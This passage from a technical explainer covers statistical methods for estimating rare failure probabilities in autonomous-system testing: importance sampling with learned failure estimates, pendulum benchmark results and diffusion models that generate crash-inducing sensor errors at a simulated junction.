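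An ordinary failure predictor trained on labelled runs avoids these problems, but it needs many examples to learn small probabilities. If the failure probability in a situation is 0.1%, estimating it to within 10% takes about 100,000 plain runs from that situation alone. Pigeon and colleagues therefore recommend using splitting or similar methods to produce the training data as well.

### Tilting every disturbance towards failure

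Instead of waiting for dangerous random events and copying the runs in which they happen, a tester can make these events more likely, as in the earlier example with "clear" and "close". If a random disturbance a, such as a sensor error, has an ordinary probability of p(a | s) and takes the simulation from state s to s′, and f is the failure probability, the ideal tilted probability is

q(a | s) = p(a | s) × f(s′) / f(s).

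Corso and colleagues use a neural network to estimate f when the model is too large for an exact calculation. The formula assumes that the disturbance fully determines the next state.

To correct for the tilt, each step of a run gets a weight of p / q, which equals f(s) / f(s′). Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel:

[f(s₀) / f(s₁)] × [f(s₁) / f(s₂)] × … × [f(s_T−₁) / f(s_T)] = f(s₀) / f(s_T).

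With the ideal tilt, every run ends in a failure, where f is 1. Each run therefore counts as exactly f(s₀), the probability that the tester wants to know, and the variance is zero. In practice, f is only an estimate, so the tester still has to calculate the weight of every run. *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network-Driven Importance Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about simulations guided by a neural network, which is also only approximate.

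In another invented example, the detector detects a van with probability 0.9 and misses it with probability 0.1. If the probability of failure is 0.001 after a detection and 0.05 after a miss, then the probability of failure before the detector runs is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059.

| | Van detected | Van missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 90% | 10% |
| Failure probability afterwards | 0.1% | 5% |
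| Tilted probability | 15% | 85% |
| Weight of this step | 5.9 | 0.118 |

Suppose the network estimates the risk after a detection as 0.01% instead of the true 0.1%. The tilted simulation then includes a detection in only 1.8% of runs, although 15% of all failures begin with one. Each of these runs gets a weight of 51 for this step instead of 5.9. The estimate is still right on average, but it varies more.

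If the network gives a risk of zero after a detection, the simulation never includes a detection, so the estimate is 0.5% instead of 0.59%, and more runs won't correct it. This can't happen with splitting, because a poor score makes some failures rare in the test but never impossible. A bad tilt can also increase the variance, with no general limit on the increase.

### Balancing a pendulum

Corso and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a simple controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. Each run has 20 steps and lasts one second. The rod falls in about one in 40,000 runs when the pushes have five possible strengths, and one in 51,000 when they vary continuously. It can fall left or right, so there are two types of failure.

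The researchers compared four methods with 50,000 runs each:

- **Plain simulation** uses the ordinary pushes.
- **The cross-entropy method** learns which pushes lead to failure but ignores the state of the rod.
- **The policy-gradient method** learns pushes that depend on the state, directly from complete runs.
- **The value-based method** learns the failure probability and uses it to tilt the pushes.

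They also varied the number of sampling distributions that each learning method could combine. The table gives the average error over ten repetitions, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| Method | Five strengths, one distribution | Five strengths, four distributions | Continuous, one distribution | Continuous, four distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | – | 103% | – |
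| Cross-entropy | 51% | 52% | 52% | 34% |
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 14% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 34% |

All three learning methods were more accurate than plain simulation, which would need about two million runs to reach an average error of 11%. But the value-based method, which learns the failure probability, worked less well than the policy-gradient method. Corso and colleagues suspect that its distributions didn't specialise because each was learning to cover both directions.

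With continuous pushes, a single distribution tended to find only one of the two directions, so the estimate included only about half of the failures. This explains the errors of about 50%. A tester who saw only these results would have no reason to suspect that the other half existed. With two distributions, the policy-gradient method covered both directions, and its error fell from 51% to 10%.

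In the racing example, a random share of the tests guards against blind spots. Mixing in ordinary pushes in a similar way didn't help with the rod, because they almost never tip it and so add few failures to a test of this size.

The best result for five strengths may be even better than it looks. All ten estimates seem to have been too high, by 11% on average, but the reference value has a standard error of 9% because it comes from five million plain runs with only about 127 failures.

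A pendulum is much simpler than a car because it gets one random push per step, while a car's sensors can make many errors at once. Corso and colleagues report that both of their methods failed in first experiments with many random variables. Delecki and colleagues later improved on the approach. They report a bias of less than 10% and at most half the variance of the methods they compared it with.

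### Generating the sensor errors directly

Testers can also train a model to generate complete sequences of errors that lead to a crash. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic samples in many small steps. Unlike the diffusion method Warner and colleagues used for a truck, this model takes the starting positions and speeds as inputs, so it can generate failures for new situations without retraining.

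The simulated car approaches a junction from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. At each of 23 time steps, the car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity, with a random error in each of the four numbers, so a complete sequence has 92 errors.

Like splitting, training uses a series of thresholds. The model generates sequences of errors, a simulator runs them, and the 10% that bring the vehicles closest together set the new threshold. The model then trains on all the sequences so far that meet the threshold. In the next round, it receives a smaller distance as its target. Unlike in splitting, every run starts from the beginning, so the simulator doesn't have to save intermediate states. Training took 16 to 90 hours for each direction on one graphics processor.

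Wang and colleagues ran 770 million plain simulations over three weeks to check the results. They measured how many generated sequences caused a crash and how well these crashes covered the variety of crashes found in plain simulation (1 means complete coverage).

| Other vehicle comes from | Crash rate, plain simulation | Crash rate, diffusion | Crash rate, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
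|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model produced crashes between 6 times (vehicles from the north) and 147,000 times (vehicles from the south) as often as plain simulation. It also covered more kinds of crash than the cross-entropy method in every direction where both methods found crashes. For vehicles from the north, the cross-entropy method had a higher crash rate than the diffusion model but about half the coverage, because it concentrated on a few kinds of crash.

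Wang and colleagues chose large sensor errors to get enough failures, so these crash rates don't describe a realistic car. If the printed value is right, the standard deviation of the position error is about 65 times the width of a lane.

As with PtoP, testers can't use the generated crashes to estimate how often the car would crash in normal operation, because Wang and colleagues don't calculate how likely the model was to generate each sequence. An inaccurate model therefore gives the tester an incomplete collection of failures rather than a wrong probability. For crashes involving vehicles from the west, more than half of the variety was missing, and the researchers could tell only because they had already found over 1,000 such crashes in 50 million plain simulations.
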